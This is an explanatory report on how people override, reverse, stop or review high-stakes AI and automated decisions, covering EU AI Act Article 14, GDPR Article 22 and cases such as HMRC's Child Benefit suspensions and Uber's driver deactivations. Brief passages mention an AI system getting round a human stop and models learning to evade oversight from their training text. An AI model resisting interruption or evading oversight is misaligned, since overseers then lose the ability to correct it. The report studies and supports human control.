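# User Override and Reversal of High-Stakes AI Systems

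## What it means to override, reverse or stop an AI system

An override replaces an AI system's output with a human decision. It is one of several controls that let people refuse, correct, undo or halt what automated systems do. Lawmakers and engineers rely on these controls wherever such systems affect health, income, liberty or physical safety. Everyday terms for the controls are imprecise. For example, "keeping a human in the loop" can mean that a clerk signs every letter, or that a manager could switch the system off but has never done so. The differences matter because each control acts at a different time and has a different effect.

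Suppose a parent claims a monthly benefit. Software compares her claim with tax records, matches her to another woman with the same name whose income is above the limit, and marks the claim as refused. The refusal appears on a caseworker's screen on Monday morning. At midnight on Wednesday, the payment run reads the file, withholds her payment and sends a letter. Five controls apply to this mistake.

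| Control | What it does | Who can use it | When | The parent's position afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disregard | Leaves the refusal on file but declines to act on it | The caseworker | While the refusal waits for someone to act | Unchanged, with the refusal still on file |
| Override | Replaces the refusal with a human decision | A caseworker or supervisor with permission to change the file | Before or while the refusal takes effect | She gets her money on time |
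| Reversal | Undoes the refusal | An official with authority to reopen the case | After the payment run | She gets her claim back, and the arrears, late |
| Safe stop | Halts the system in a condition that causes no further harm | Whoever runs the system | At any time | No new refusals for anyone, but hers stands |
| Human review | Puts the decision before a person with power to change it | She asks, an official decides | Usually after the letter arrives | Unchanged until the reviewer decides |

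Disregard is the weakest of the five in this case. A caseworker who ignores the refusal achieves nothing, because the payment run will still read the file on Wednesday. Disregard protects people only where an output is advice that has no effect until somebody acts on it. *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI* (Herrmann, 2026) gives the example of a plant operator who ignores a warning that a pump needs replacing and keeps it running to see whether it will last.

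Override and reversal differ only in timing. If the caseworker corrects the refusal on Tuesday, the correction is an override, and the parent never learns that anything went wrong. By Thursday she has missed a payment, so the same correction is a reversal. Human review can end in an override, a reversal or a confirmation of the refusal, so review does not by itself change the decision. An official who can explain the decision to her but has no power to change it has not reviewed it.

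### Who holds which control

The caseworker is the operator, who uses the system to do a task. The overseer is the person assigned to watch the system and entitled to intervene in it. The parent is the affected person and has no access to the system. One employee can be both operator and overseer, but the person running a system may also be just a user with no oversight duties, a point made in *Secure human oversight of AI* (2025). *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) puts the two jobs on separate layers. In its example, a radiologist reads brain scans with an AI tool, while a senior radiologist audits the diagnoses and a safety officer watches for drift in the tool's performance. TechDispatch's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a briefing from the European Data Protection Supervisor, uses "operator" for the trained person with authority to override,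 whom this report calls the overseer. The provider develops the system and puts it on the market, and the deployer uses it under its own authority. Together they decide which controls exist and who may use them.

A British case shows how unevenly control can be divided between an agency and the people its decisions affect. Between August and October 2025, HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), the tax authority, which also pays Child Benefit, opened enquiries into 23,794 claimants whose flight records suggested they might have left the country. It suspended their payments at once and wrote to ask for proof of residence. HMRC told the National Audit Office, which examined the case in *HMRC's use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026), that its staff suspended the payments without automated decision-making. The case therefore involves data matching and human staff, not an AI system acting alone.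 HMRC's chief executive, John-Paul Marks (2026), wrote to Parliament that by late July 2026 about 14,400 of some 23,700 closed cases had proved eligible.

A claimant in this exercise could not override or stop anything. She could telephone, send documents and, after a final refusal, ask for a "mandatory reconsideration", HMRC's term for a formal review. Staff had some discretion over suspensions but few ways to tell when to use it. In a 2024 pilot, experienced officers had first searched payroll tax records for signs of a current UK job, and had dropped 12% of the matches because they found such signs. For the larger exercise, HMRC brought in temporary staff, judged the check too complicated for them and moved it to the end of the process. It was also unclear who oversaw the exercise, because HMRC had not appointed a single senior owner. Managers did have the power to stop, and they used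 it in late October.

### Approving, supervising and reviewing afterwards

People can oversee an AI system's output before, while or after it takes effect. Approval means the output has no effect until a person agrees to it. Supervision means the output takes effect unless a person intervenes. Review afterwards means a person examines outputs that have already taken effect, and can at best reverse them or improve later ones.

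In *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, Baum and Laux (2026) call approval a gate and supervision a switch. If the human is absent or overloaded, work that needs approval waits, while supervised work continues. They distinguish supervision from later review by whether a person can act before the output takes effect, however many hours that involves. A clerk who checks the day's refusals at five o'clock is supervising if they go out at midnight, but doing later review if they went out at noon.

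*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) rates approval as the strongest of these arrangements, but also the slowest and prone to become rubber-stamping as volume rises. Supervision is faster but relies on vigilance, which fades. Review in aggregate can handle large volumes but finds harm to individuals late. The book recommends layering the three according to the stakes, with approval for cases above a set value or involving vulnerable people. That seems right, provided there are few enough approvals for someone to think about each one. Routine approval provides no oversight, according to *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026), though it still leaves a record that someone signed off.

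The law can also require a gate that the software lacks. Australian legislation of 2022 required a human decision-maker to consider a jobseeker's circumstances before cutting off income support. The news agency AAP reported in *welfare recipient payments were unlawfully cancelled* that 964 people nonetheless lost their payments automatically between April 2022 and July 2024. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* describes the cause in its subtitle, "when the law is changed but the system isn't".

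### Automation bias and the timing condition

Even a person with the time and authority to disagree with a system may not do so because of automation bias, the tendency to follow a system's output even when other evidence shows it to be wrong. TechDispatch describes an experiment, published in *Radiology* in 2023, in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from an AI tool. Their accuracy fell significantly when the suggestions were wrong, and experienced radiologists were also affected. The briefing also cites Cummings (2017), whose work on aviation found that time pressure can worsen the bias. People also make false overrides, in which they replace a correct output with a wrong one, so a high override rate does not prove that oversight is good.

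For an override to prevent harm, someone has to notice the error, decide what to do and do it before it is too late. Let T be the time to intervene, which runs from the first sign of an error to the point where harm can no longer be prevented. The condition is then:

time to notice + time to decide + time to act < T

When HMRC restarted its Child Benefit enquiries in March 2026, it gave claimants a month to prove their eligibility before suspending payments. Suppose, using invented but plausible figures, that a claimant reads the letter on day 4 and takes 10 days to work out what HMRC wants and collect it. HMRC then takes 7 days to receive the papers and clear the case. The total is 21 days, which is less than the T of about 30, so the condition holds and the payment never stops.

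In the 2025 exercise, HMRC suspended the payment when it opened the enquiry, and the claimant learned of the suspension from the letter. Her T, measured to the moment of suspension, was therefore zero. The same 21 days were now 21 days too long, and she could not have responded in time however diligent she was.

Time spent on paperwork also counts toward the total. People who had travelled to countries in the European Economic Area received a 14-page letter with over 70 questions, while others received six pages. If the longer form had doubled the 10 days in the example, the total would have been 31 days, and even a month's notice would not have been enough.

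T also depends on who is looking. An officer with the payroll records open could have seen a UK job before the enquiry began, and so had time that the claimant did not. By contrast, Baum and Laux observe that a car's emergency braking happens too fast for anyone to correct as it happens; people can only adjust its sensitivity beforehand. Automation bias affects the first term of the sum, because an overseer who trusts the output may never notice the error, however long T is.

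### Stops that endanger, reversals that fall short

Stopping a system requires less knowledge than overriding it, because the person need only know that something is wrong, not what the right output would be. But stopping is safe only if it leaves the system in a safe state. A car that stops in the fast lane of a motorway becomes an obstacle to vehicles closing at 30 metres a second, so someone or something has to keep steering until it reaches the hard shoulder. A ventilator has no safe "off" while a patient depends on it to breathe. If its automatic adjustment goes wrong, the safe state is more likely a fixed pattern of breaths and an alarm that brings a nurse. Designers have to choose these safe states in advance, because a person in a hurry will not invent one.

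Users also avoid stopping a system. Herrmann argues that the prospect of a slow restart leads them to let a doubtful process continue. He describes lorry drivers who switch off a brake assistant because it reacts to cars joining from a slip road, and who then sometimes forget to switch it on again. He proposes a temporary interruption that ends automatically after a preset time. This would suit the lorry better than the benefit office, where a stop prevents new errors but doesn't correct existing ones. HMRC stopped opening enquiries at the end of October 2025, and Marks gives an October figure of 20,800 enquiries still open. Staff then had to run the payroll check they had skipped, and by mid-November this had led to the automatic reinstatement of 5,327 payments.

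A stop may also miss some of the routes by which a system acts, so whoever orders it needs a complete list of them. The charity Brotherhood of St. Laurence, in *Urgent employment services reform needed to address compliance failings* (2025), drew attention to another 45 Australians who automatically lost their payments even after the government had introduced a pause. The Commonwealth Ombudsman traces those cancellations to one section of the social security legislation and dates the pause on that section to 24 September 2024.

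The effects of an AI system's actions vary in how fully they can be reversed. A technician can restore a deleted file exactly from a copy, but restoring a copy will not recall a message sent by an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks by taking actions. Missed payments can be almost fully reversed. HMRC backdated the payments of eligible claimants, so they received the correct total, but this could not undo the weeks they had spent without the money. Such losses can only be compensated, which means taking a new action to offset a harm that cannot be undone. By April 2026, HMRC had found some 14,100 claimants eligible and had paid £3,200 in compensation to 51 people, roughly £63 each. HMRC cited the low total as a sign of how claimants had fared. This is weak evidence, because claimants had to show financial loss or distress to get anything, and the National Audit Office found that HMRC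 had little data on their experience. Some harms cannot be reversed at all, such as a patient's death from a wrong dose.

### What makes a use high-stakes

The obvious test is severity, meaning how much harm follows if the output is wrong and nobody catches it. Severity depends on the circumstances of those affected as well as the size of the error. Child Benefit pays £27.05 a week for a first child, and some households would barely miss that money while others spend it on food. The Commonwealth Ombudsman describes people on income support as economically vulnerable and says they need the money for basic living necessities.

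Whether an error can be reversed is a separate consideration. A late correction still has value if officials can fully undo a serious error, but otherwise the only protection is the timing condition, which requires that people can act before the output takes effect.

The remaining test is whether the affected person can avoid the system. A listener can skip a recommended song, and a shopper can try another shop. But a parent cannot take her Child Benefit claim to a competing office, and a pedestrian cannot choose which of the cars coming towards her are self-driving. European Union law has its own list of "high-risk" uses, but this test does not depend on it.

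## The European Union's rule that high-risk AI must be open to override

The European Union's AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is a general law on artificial intelligence that entered into force on 1 August 2024. Its Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively, including the ability to disregard, override or reverse an output and to stop the system in a safe state. Under an amendment of July 2026, this requirement will first apply from 2 December 2027 to a list of sensitive uses, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products.

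### Which systems count as high-risk

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) describe two ways an AI system can be classified as high-risk. The first applies if the system is a product covered by the product safety laws in the Act's Annex I, or a safety component of one, and the product must pass an assessment by an outside body. Many medical devices fall into this group. The second applies if the system's use is listed in Annex III, which covers eight areas. The law firm Cuatrecasas gives these as biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration and border control, and justice and democratic processes. Deciding who receives a public benefit falls under essential services.

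On both routes, classification depends on the system's intended purpose, as the provider describes it in instructions, sales material and technical documents. A provider whose marketing promotes high-risk uses cannot avoid the classification by excluding those uses in its terms of service. The law firm Arthur Cox reads the draft guidelines to mean that human involvement does not affect the classification either, because it cannot change what a system is for. If it did, an agency could have a clerk sign every letter and so avoid the rule that the clerk must be able to refuse.

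The Act covers only systems that infer from their input how to generate outputs, and the Commission stresses that not all automated decision-making meets this definition. A program that matches names by fixed rules may therefore fall outside the Act, even if it withholds the same payment. The amending law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), also narrowed the product route. A safety component must now be intended to prevent or reduce risks to people's health and safety or to property, so AI that only assists users or improves performance does not count. *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* describes how machinery has moved to a part of Annex I where sector law governs instead.

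### The five abilities

The amendment did not change Article 14. In the European Commission's *Article 14*, an online text consolidated to 27 July 2026, paragraph 1 requires that people be able to oversee the system effectively while it is in use, with a suitable interface. Under paragraph 2, oversight aims to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, in particular those that remain once the provider has met the Act's other requirements. Oversight therefore adds to those requirements, which cover matters such as accuracy, and does not replace them. Paragraph 3 requires the oversight measures to match the system's risks, autonomy and context, and divides them between provider and deployer.

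Paragraph 4 lists five abilities that overseers must have. Points (a) to (c) concern knowledge. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, monitor it for anomalies, remain aware of automation bias, and interpret the output correctly. Points (d) and (e) concern the power to act. For the timing condition, knowledge shortens the time overseers need to notice a problem and decide what to do, and power shortens the time they need to act. Article 14 doesn't specify how long any of these steps may take.

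Under point (d), the overseer must be able to decide, "in any particular situation", not to use the system or otherwise to "disregard, override or reverse" its output. In the earlier example of the wrongly refused parent, not using the system means that the caseworker assesses her claim by hand from the start. The three quoted verbs match the controls of the same names in that example. Because the caseworker must be able to depart from the system on this one claim, a master switch that turns the software off for everyone would not satisfy point (d).

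Because point (d) uses the word "or", a provider could argue that it requires only that an overseer be able to disregard an output. That argument fails in the benefit office, where disregarding an output achieves nothing and so could not count as effective oversight under paragraph 1. It is more plausible for a tool that only gives advice.

Point (d) covers reversing the system's output but does not mention the consequences of that output. Changing "refused" back to "granted" reverses the output, but it does not by itself deal with the arrears, the letter or the weeks without money. Article 14 also does not oblige the overseer to use her ability to reverse an output, even when the output is plainly wrong.

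Point (e) requires that the overseer can intervene in the system's operation, or interrupt it with a "stop" button or similar procedure that halts it in a safe state. Simply cutting the power to a ventilator would therefore not meet this requirement. Article 14 does not define a safe state, so the provider has to work one out for each system. In the benefit office, stopping the whole payment run would leave every family without its payment. A safe state there is probably one that continues approved payments and holds new refusals for a person to review.

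Recital 73, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, addresses the risk that a system could get round a stop. According to In Principle's *Human oversight of AI systems*, the recital provides that a system should, where appropriate, have built-in constraints that it cannot override and that guarantee it responds to human intervention.

### What the provider builds and what the deployer must supply

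Under paragraph 3, the provider must build measures into the system, identify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both, before the system reaches the market. For example, it could build a screen that shows the caseworker the tax record behind a refusal, and specify in the instructions that a second official must check refusals in households with children.

Article 26 covers deployers. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026), a formal model of penalties under the Act, summarises their duty as assigning oversight to competent, trained staff with sufficient authority. Andrews adds in *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* that these staff need support. The German technical association VDE lists further duties in the article, including using relevant and representative input data and suspending use when risks or malfunctions arise. The duty to suspend use goes further than Article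 14, which only ensures that an overseer can stop the system.

A provider can build an override into its software, but the authority to use it has to come from the deployer. Suppose the caseworker needs a supervisor's signature to change a refusal, and the supervisor is away until Thursday. The caseworker knows how to use the override, but the parent still loses Wednesday's payment. The provider may have fully met Article 14, while the deployer has a problem under Article 26, which requires it to give the people overseeing the system the necessary authority.

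Neither arrangement includes the parent. Article 14 gives powers to overseers, and her claim to have a person review the decision rests mainly on data-protection law.

### Two people for a biometric match

Paragraph 5 adds a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, the picking of a person out of a large population by face or another bodily feature. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. In Baum and Laux's terms, this rule is a gate and the powers in paragraph 4 are switches.

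The protection depends on the two reviewers confirming each match "separately". Suppose, for illustration, that each reviewer wrongly confirms one false match in ten. If their errors are independent, both will confirm the same false match one time in a hundred. If the second reviewer simply follows the first one's answer, both will confirm it one time in ten, and the agency will have paid for a second reviewer who adds no protection.

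The requirement for two separate verifiers does not apply in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where Union or national law provides that it is disproportionate. This exception could cover many of the cases the rule would otherwise govern, since authorities in these areas are among the main users of the technology. A police force cannot exempt itself, because the judgement has to come from law. The exception lifts only the requirement for two verifiers, so the abilities in paragraph 4 still apply to an exempt system.

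### How absolute the duty is

*Doctrine as a Fixed Point* says that Article 14 requires that a human be able to override the system, not that a human be present. The article's own wording is more hedged.

The phrase "when technically feasible" is the less dangerous of the rule's two main qualifiers because it applies only to building measures into the system. Paragraph 3 still requires oversight measures, whether built in or carried out by the deployer, so a provider that cannot build an override into the software must specify something for the deployer to do.

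"As appropriate and proportionate" applies more widely, because it opens paragraph 4 and covers all five abilities, including override and stop. A provider could read it to mean that overseers of a particular system don't need the power to override individual outputs. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) ties the phrase to the findings of the risk-management process that the Act requires. On that reading, a provider would need a documented risk analysis to justify omitting the override, and the inconvenience of building one would not be enough. A provider could reasonably make that case for software that balances an electricity grid many times a second, because nobody could override its outputs one at a time. The proportionate measure would be the power to return the grid to manual control. It is hard to see how a provider could make a similar case for a benefit refusal that waits two days for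 a payment run.

Paragraph 1 has no such qualifier, so its duty to make oversight effective is close to absolute, unlike the conditional duty to provide an override button. A provider may replace one control with another, but people must still be able to oversee the system effectively. If no combination of measures achieves this, the natural reading is that the provider may not sell the system for that use. However, Gaube and colleagues list what should happen in such cases as an open question, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively.

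### The draft standard and the new dates

Providers will look for the detail in a technical standard. Under the Act, a system that conforms to a harmonised standard, one that the EU has published in its Official Journal, is presumed to meet the corresponding legal requirement. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC first planned to cover oversight, logging and transparency in a single document. By 2026 oversight had its own draft, prEN 18229-3, which the German standards body issued for public comment on 7 August. According to the British standards body's *BS EN 18229-3 AI trustworthiness framework*, the draft is mainly for organisations that place AI systems on the market or put them into service, and it is not specific to any sector.

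The full draft costs at least €105.20, but DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) publicly shows its table of contents. Disregard, override, reverse and safe state transition each have a separate clause under the functional requirements, which suggests that the drafters do not regard the three verbs in point (d) as interchangeable. The decision not to use the system has no clause of its own there, which makes sense if it depends more on the deployer's permission than on a software function.

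Other headings cover matters that Article 14 leaves open. One clause concerns the "reaction timeframe", another "overload and conflict", and another testing for automation bias, whereas the Act requires only awareness of it. The draft groups oversight measures into retrospective review, intervention triggered by an alert, and continuous monitoring. It also has a clause on the "technical infeasibility of real-time human intervention", so the drafters evidently expect some systems to act too quickly for a person to correct them in time. The headings do not show whether that clause requires a substitute safeguard or grants an exemption, which is the most important question about the draft. A later heading, "limitations on residual risk", is among the clauses on measures the deployer carries out.

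The comment period closed on 7 October 2026. The European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025), updated on 21 October 2026, listed one published harmonised standard, on quality management, and described the rest as still under development. CEN and CENELEC (2025) had already adopted an exceptional procedure to speed up their work on AI. Under it, if the public enquiry on a draft ends positively, they skip the formal vote and address the comments in the next version. If they use this procedure for the oversight draft, objections to its override clauses will not change the first edition.

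The process has also drawn a complaint about openness. In the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026), published on 27 November, Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho asked the Commission for more transparency around the bodies that write these standards. Openness matters more here than for most technical standards because the text will determine what a legal safeguard for fundamental rights means in practice.

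Late standards are also a main reason the EU postponed its duties for high-risk AI. The standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. According to the recitals of Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, this delay and slow preparation by national authorities made the burden heavier than expected. The regulation, dated 8 July 2026, entered into force on 27 July, six days before the Annex III duties would have begun. It postponed those duties from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and the duties for regulated products from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028.

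Some systems have even longer to comply. According to the Commission's draft guidelines, the Act exempts systems already in use before a cut-off date unless their design changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply even if their design stays the same, but they have until 2 August 2030 to do so. A benefits agency could therefore lawfully run an old, unchanged system for almost four more years without the override that Article 14 describes.

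### A benefit office that follows the Spanish guide

The most detailed official account of compliance comes from Spain's agency for AI supervision, AESIA (2025). Its non-binding guide to Article 14, published in December 2025, works through an invented system that grants aid to families. The software analyses each application and proposes an amount. A public official then checks each proposal against the family's economic and social information and sets the final amount. This is approval in the strict sense, and AESIA chose it because the decision heavily affects the family and does not require an immediate answer.

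The official needs information to do this. AESIA wants the system to show, in plain language, whether its proposals follow the aid policy, how accurately it has predicted social exclusion, and how consistently it treats similar families. It should also be able to show a family why it refused their application and what circumstances would have led to an award.

| Element | Provider | Deployer |
|---|---|---|
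| Level of autonomy | Builds the mechanisms for approval or later reversal | Chooses the level and writes the procedure |
| Interface | Supplies it | Uses it to monitor the system |
| Forced errors | Builds the test mode | Runs the tests and analyses how staff respond |
| Deactivation | Builds and documents the mechanism | Keeps the service running without the system |

The guide's best idea is the forced-error mode, in which the system deliberately proposes an amount that does not fit a family's income and needs. The official has to notice the error, mark the proposal as wrong and enter the right range. AESIA limits the mode to testing and training because a planted error in live use could become a real one. In live use, the system records both its proposal and the official's final action. An auditor could compare the two to see how often officials disagree with the software, although a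 low rate could mean either that the system is good or that officials are inattentive.

AESIA sets no pass mark for the forced-error test and no minimum time per case, and it recommends validating every action in high-risk uses even when the volume is high. An official with 200 proposals to validate in an eight-hour day has 2.4 minutes for each. At that pace, the office would have the signatures, the log and the training certificates, but the proposals would get very little review. The example also focuses on the moment before the award and does not describe how an official would undo a wrong payment after the family had received it.

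### Whether the duty is too vague to test

Critics of Article 14 can point to how little it specifies. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) describes the article's central duty as functional and relatively non-prescriptive. The article sets no maximum caseload, response time or share of errors that an overseer must catch. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) tries to make the article more concrete by turning it into questions for recruitment software, such as whether a human remains in control of individual decisions, who is responsible for oversight, and what level of AI literacy overseers need. But a company could answer every question without showing that any recruiter has ever rejected the software's ranking.

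*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) anticipates methods ranging from checklists to experiments that measure whether oversight works in its actual setting. One sample checklist item is that the overseer knows about the tendency to trust AI outputs too much, but an overseer who knows this can still follow a wrong output. This weakness is partly due to the law, because point (b) of paragraph 4 requires only that overseers be able to "remain aware" of automation bias. Gaube and colleagues add that researchers do not yet understand the conditions for effective oversight, so legislators could hardly have specified them in 2024.

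One argument for flexibility is that the Act covers very different systems. A response time that suits exam marking would be too slow for a medical device, and a caseload that suits asylum claims would leave a benefit office unable to keep up. Baum and Laux also argue that supervision by someone with a real capacity to intervene may protect people better than a rule that puts a human into every decision, which is how they read the wording of data-protection law. The official with 2.4 minutes per family, for example, might catch more errors if she examined 20 doubtful cases properly and let the other 180 through, provided that the system, or a random sample, could pick out the right 20.

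Article 14 is also hard to apply to AI agents. *Regulating AI Agents* argues that the abilities listed in Article 14(4) presuppose a framework of control that is difficult to establish for agents in practice. *AI Agents Under EU Law* reads the article as requiring a separate decision about how much oversight each action needs, and finds that no existing infrastructure for enforcing rules on running agents can do this. On this reading, the flexible rule is more demanding than a fixed one. The paper also warns that language models learn from texts containing many examples of people and organisations evading oversight.

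Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the Act's requirements for high-risk systems are already excessive and that the 2026 amendment only postponed the problem. This criticism is compatible with the complaint that the Act is vague, because a firm that cannot tell what would satisfy the Act may build more than it needs to, or may produce paperwork instead because that is cheaper.

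The Act's flexibility about which control a system needs is much easier to defend than its flexibility about evidence, because the provider makes the first judgement of what is proportionate and has an interest in the answer. The Act could let each provider choose its own reaction time but require it to state that time and show that overseers meet it. In the benefit office, the provider would state that a caseworker has from Monday morning until midnight on Wednesday to correct a refusal, and the agency would report how many planted errors its staff caught within that time in tests.

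## The right of an affected person to have an automated decision reviewed

In the European Union, a parent whose benefit claim was refused by software can seek a human review mainly through Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018. Article 22 covers automated decisions about people whether or not the software counts as AI, so it also applies to the fixed-rule programs that fall outside the AI Act.

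### When a decision counts as solely automated

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to decisions that are based solely on automated processing of personal data and have legal or similarly significant effects on them. Refusing someone a benefit has a legal effect. Refusing someone a loan often has a similarly significant effect, but recommending a song does not.

Most disputes are about the word "solely". In guidelines revised in 2018, European data-protection regulators said that the human reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision and must consider all the relevant data. They rejected the literal reading, which would let an agency avoid the article by having a clerk click "confirm" on 500 decisions a day. TechDispatch likewise lists as a flawed assumption the belief that a human supervisor takes a system out of the category of automated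 decision-making.

Under the article's three exceptions, an organisation may take a solely automated decision if it is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it and lays down suitable safeguards, or if the person has explicitly consented. Where the organisation relies on contract or consent, it must let the person obtain human intervention, express her point of view and contest the decision. Human intervention alone would not help the parent whom the software matched to the wrong tax record, because an official who looked at that record again would see the same income and refuse her again. For the error to be found, she must be able to tell the official that the record is not hers.

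This protection has two gaps for someone in her position. First, a benefits agency will usually rely on a law that authorises the decision, and Article 22 leaves the choice of safeguards to that law. Second, the GDPR gives an organisation a month to respond to a request, or up to three if the request is complex. Article 22 does not suspend the decision in the meantime, so her payment still stops on Wednesday. In practice, the right usually leads to a reversal and seldom to an override.

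### When a credit score is itself the decision

In December 2023 the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on who makes the decision when one company calculates a score and another acts on it. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, had supplied information about a woman to a lender, which refused her a loan. She asked SCHUFA what data it held on her and how it had scored her. SCHUFA gave her the score and an outline of the method but kept the weighting of the factors secret, and argued that only the lender made a decision.

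The Court disagreed, holding that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the company receiving it "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to make, perform or end a contract. The German court that referred the case had found that banks refuse consumer loans to applicants with low scores in almost all cases. Under SCHUFA's argument, the woman could not have required either company to explain the score, because the lender did not have the information to do so and SCHUFA, which did, would not have counted as making a decision.

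The judgment does not specify how strongly a bank must rely on a score to meet the test. A bank that refuses 98 of every 100 applicants below a certain score plainly meets it. If it refuses 60, a court would have to look at what else the bank considered. The ruling also complicates the argument in Hennis (2026), *Meaningful Human Involvement Is Not A Rubber Stamp*, that Article 22 does not distinguish between provider and deployer and places responsibility on the organisation that made the decision. That is right but incomplete, because after SCHUFA a supplier that scores people may be that organisation.

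The Court read Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, so an organisation can breach it even if nobody has invoked the right. This is the more important point for people who do not know about the software.

A second ruling, in February 2025, addressed what information a person needs to contest a decision. A mobile phone company in Austria had refused a customer a contract worth about €10 a month after an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet. The Court held that she was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. A complex formula would not be enough, though it might be sufficient to tell her how far different data would have changed the result. If the company claims a trade secret, it must disclose the information to the regulator or court, which then weighs the company's interest in secrecy against the person's right to an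 explanation.

### Drivers dismissed by software

Another way for a company to avoid Article 22 is to claim that a human reviewed the decision. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled on such a claim in April 2023, after Uber had deactivated the accounts of drivers in Britain and Portugal for alleged fraud. Uber maintained that its risk staff had examined the cases, and a lower court had accepted this in 2021. The appeal court found that Uber had failed to show that its staff's involvement was much more than symbolic, and that the drivers had had no chance to give their side to whoever reviewed their cases. In a parallel case against Ola, another ride-hailing company, the court required an explanation of how fraud scores and earnings profiles fed into automated decisions about drivers' work.

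The court expected Uber to prove that real review had taken place. Drivers cannot see what happens in a company's risk department, so a rule that made them prove there was no real review would be nearly useless. But enforcing the judgment took further litigation. In October 2023 an Amsterdam court found that Uber had not given two of the drivers the explanation it owed them, and held it liable for €584,000 in penalties.

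The Dutch data-protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000 in August 2026. The French regulator CNIL reports in *Automated decisions* (2026) that Uber had, without any human involvement, suspended drivers on suspicion of fraud and suspended or permanently removed others for low customer ratings. Hennis notes that the authority found a separate breach in Uber's failure to tell drivers it was making such decisions. Uber says that people now take part in these decisions and that drivers can challenge them. The Next Web's *Uber is fined 825 million euros over automated driver suspensions* reports that Uber will appeal.

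The size of the fine gives other companies a reason to involve a competent person in the process. But the fine came late for the drivers. The French human rights association Ligue des droits de l'Homme had complained on behalf of more than 170 of them in 2020, and drivers earn nothing from Uber while their accounts are blocked.

### The pending reform of Article 22

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewriting the article as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU data law. The proposal would have replaced the right not to be subject to an automated decision with a statement that such decisions are allowed where one of the three exceptions applies. It would also have let a company treat automation as necessary for a contract even where a person could make the decision.

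The digital rights network EDRi (2026) objected that the proposal moved away from a prohibition with limited exceptions. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national regulators, and the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) asked for clarification in a joint opinion, summarised in the EDPB's *Digital Omnibus*. They also wanted to keep the prohibition in principle that the Court had recognised, according to Cuatrecasas' *EDPB and EDPS publish Joint Opinion on the Digital Omnibus Proposal*.

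Member states have moved back towards the existing text. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) welcomed an early compromise that appeared to drop the change to the article's structure. The Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus* (2026), a draft from May, again refers to a right not to be subject to such decisions and keeps the rights to human intervention, to be heard and to contest the decision. But its preamble still states that a company may automate a decision that a human could also have taken.

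That sentence deserves more attention than the dispute over structure. The three exceptions are the same under either wording, but the contract exception restrains companies only if "necessary" is applied as a real requirement. A lender could always employ people to assess loans. If that no longer undermines its claim that automation is necessary, the lender can fully automate its decisions much more easily, and the applicant depends on her right to a review afterwards.

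None of this has changed Article 22 yet. The member states agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026, but the European Parliament had not yet adopted its own (Rijo, 2026, *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks*). A joint draft report by two of the Parliament's committees largely preserves the safeguards on automated decisions, according to MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026). In mid-November, Turki (2026), in *Geplante Änderungen der DSGVO*, still described the changes as planned. Turki also cites a European Trade Union Institute study concluding that the package would weaken workers' data rights. Uber drivers have used one of those rights, access to their own data, to defend their position at work.

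### The British replacement

The United Kingdom kept the GDPR after leaving the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D. The new articles have been in force since February 2026.

Article 22A defines a decision as solely automated if no human is meaningfully involved in taking it. Article 22B restricts these decisions where they use sensitive data, such as data about health or ethnic origin. Other significant decisions no longer need to fit one of three exceptions. Instead, Article 22C requires the organisation to tell the person about the decision and let her make representations, obtain human intervention and contest it. Article 22D allows a minister to make regulations on what counts as meaningful involvement.

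Computer Weekly's *Regulating automated decision making in the Data Use and Access Bill* described the restrictions as "materially relaxed" while the measure was still before Parliament. Silkie Carlo, director of the campaign group Big Brother Watch, later told a parliamentary committee that the Act had "decimated" people's protections, as Computer Weekly reported. The criticism is strong in the case of a job applicant or borrower, since the company can now automate first and offer a review later. It applies less clearly to the parent. Article 22C covers decisions authorised by statute as well as contracts, so its list of rights includes her, while the EU's list does not. However, she gains little from this because earlier British law already gave people in her position a right to ask for reconsideration.

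In September 2026, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights considered what human involvement means. Its report, *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), calls for a dedicated AI Bill and a new regulator. Crick (2026), in *Human rights in the loop*, quotes the committee's finding that "the mere presence of a 'human in the loop' is not enough". The committee says the reviewer should be informed and independent enough to reach an objective view, rather than one simply shaped by the system's output. Crick, a government scientific adviser writing in a personal capacity, adds that the reviewer needs permission and practical power to act on that view in the time available.

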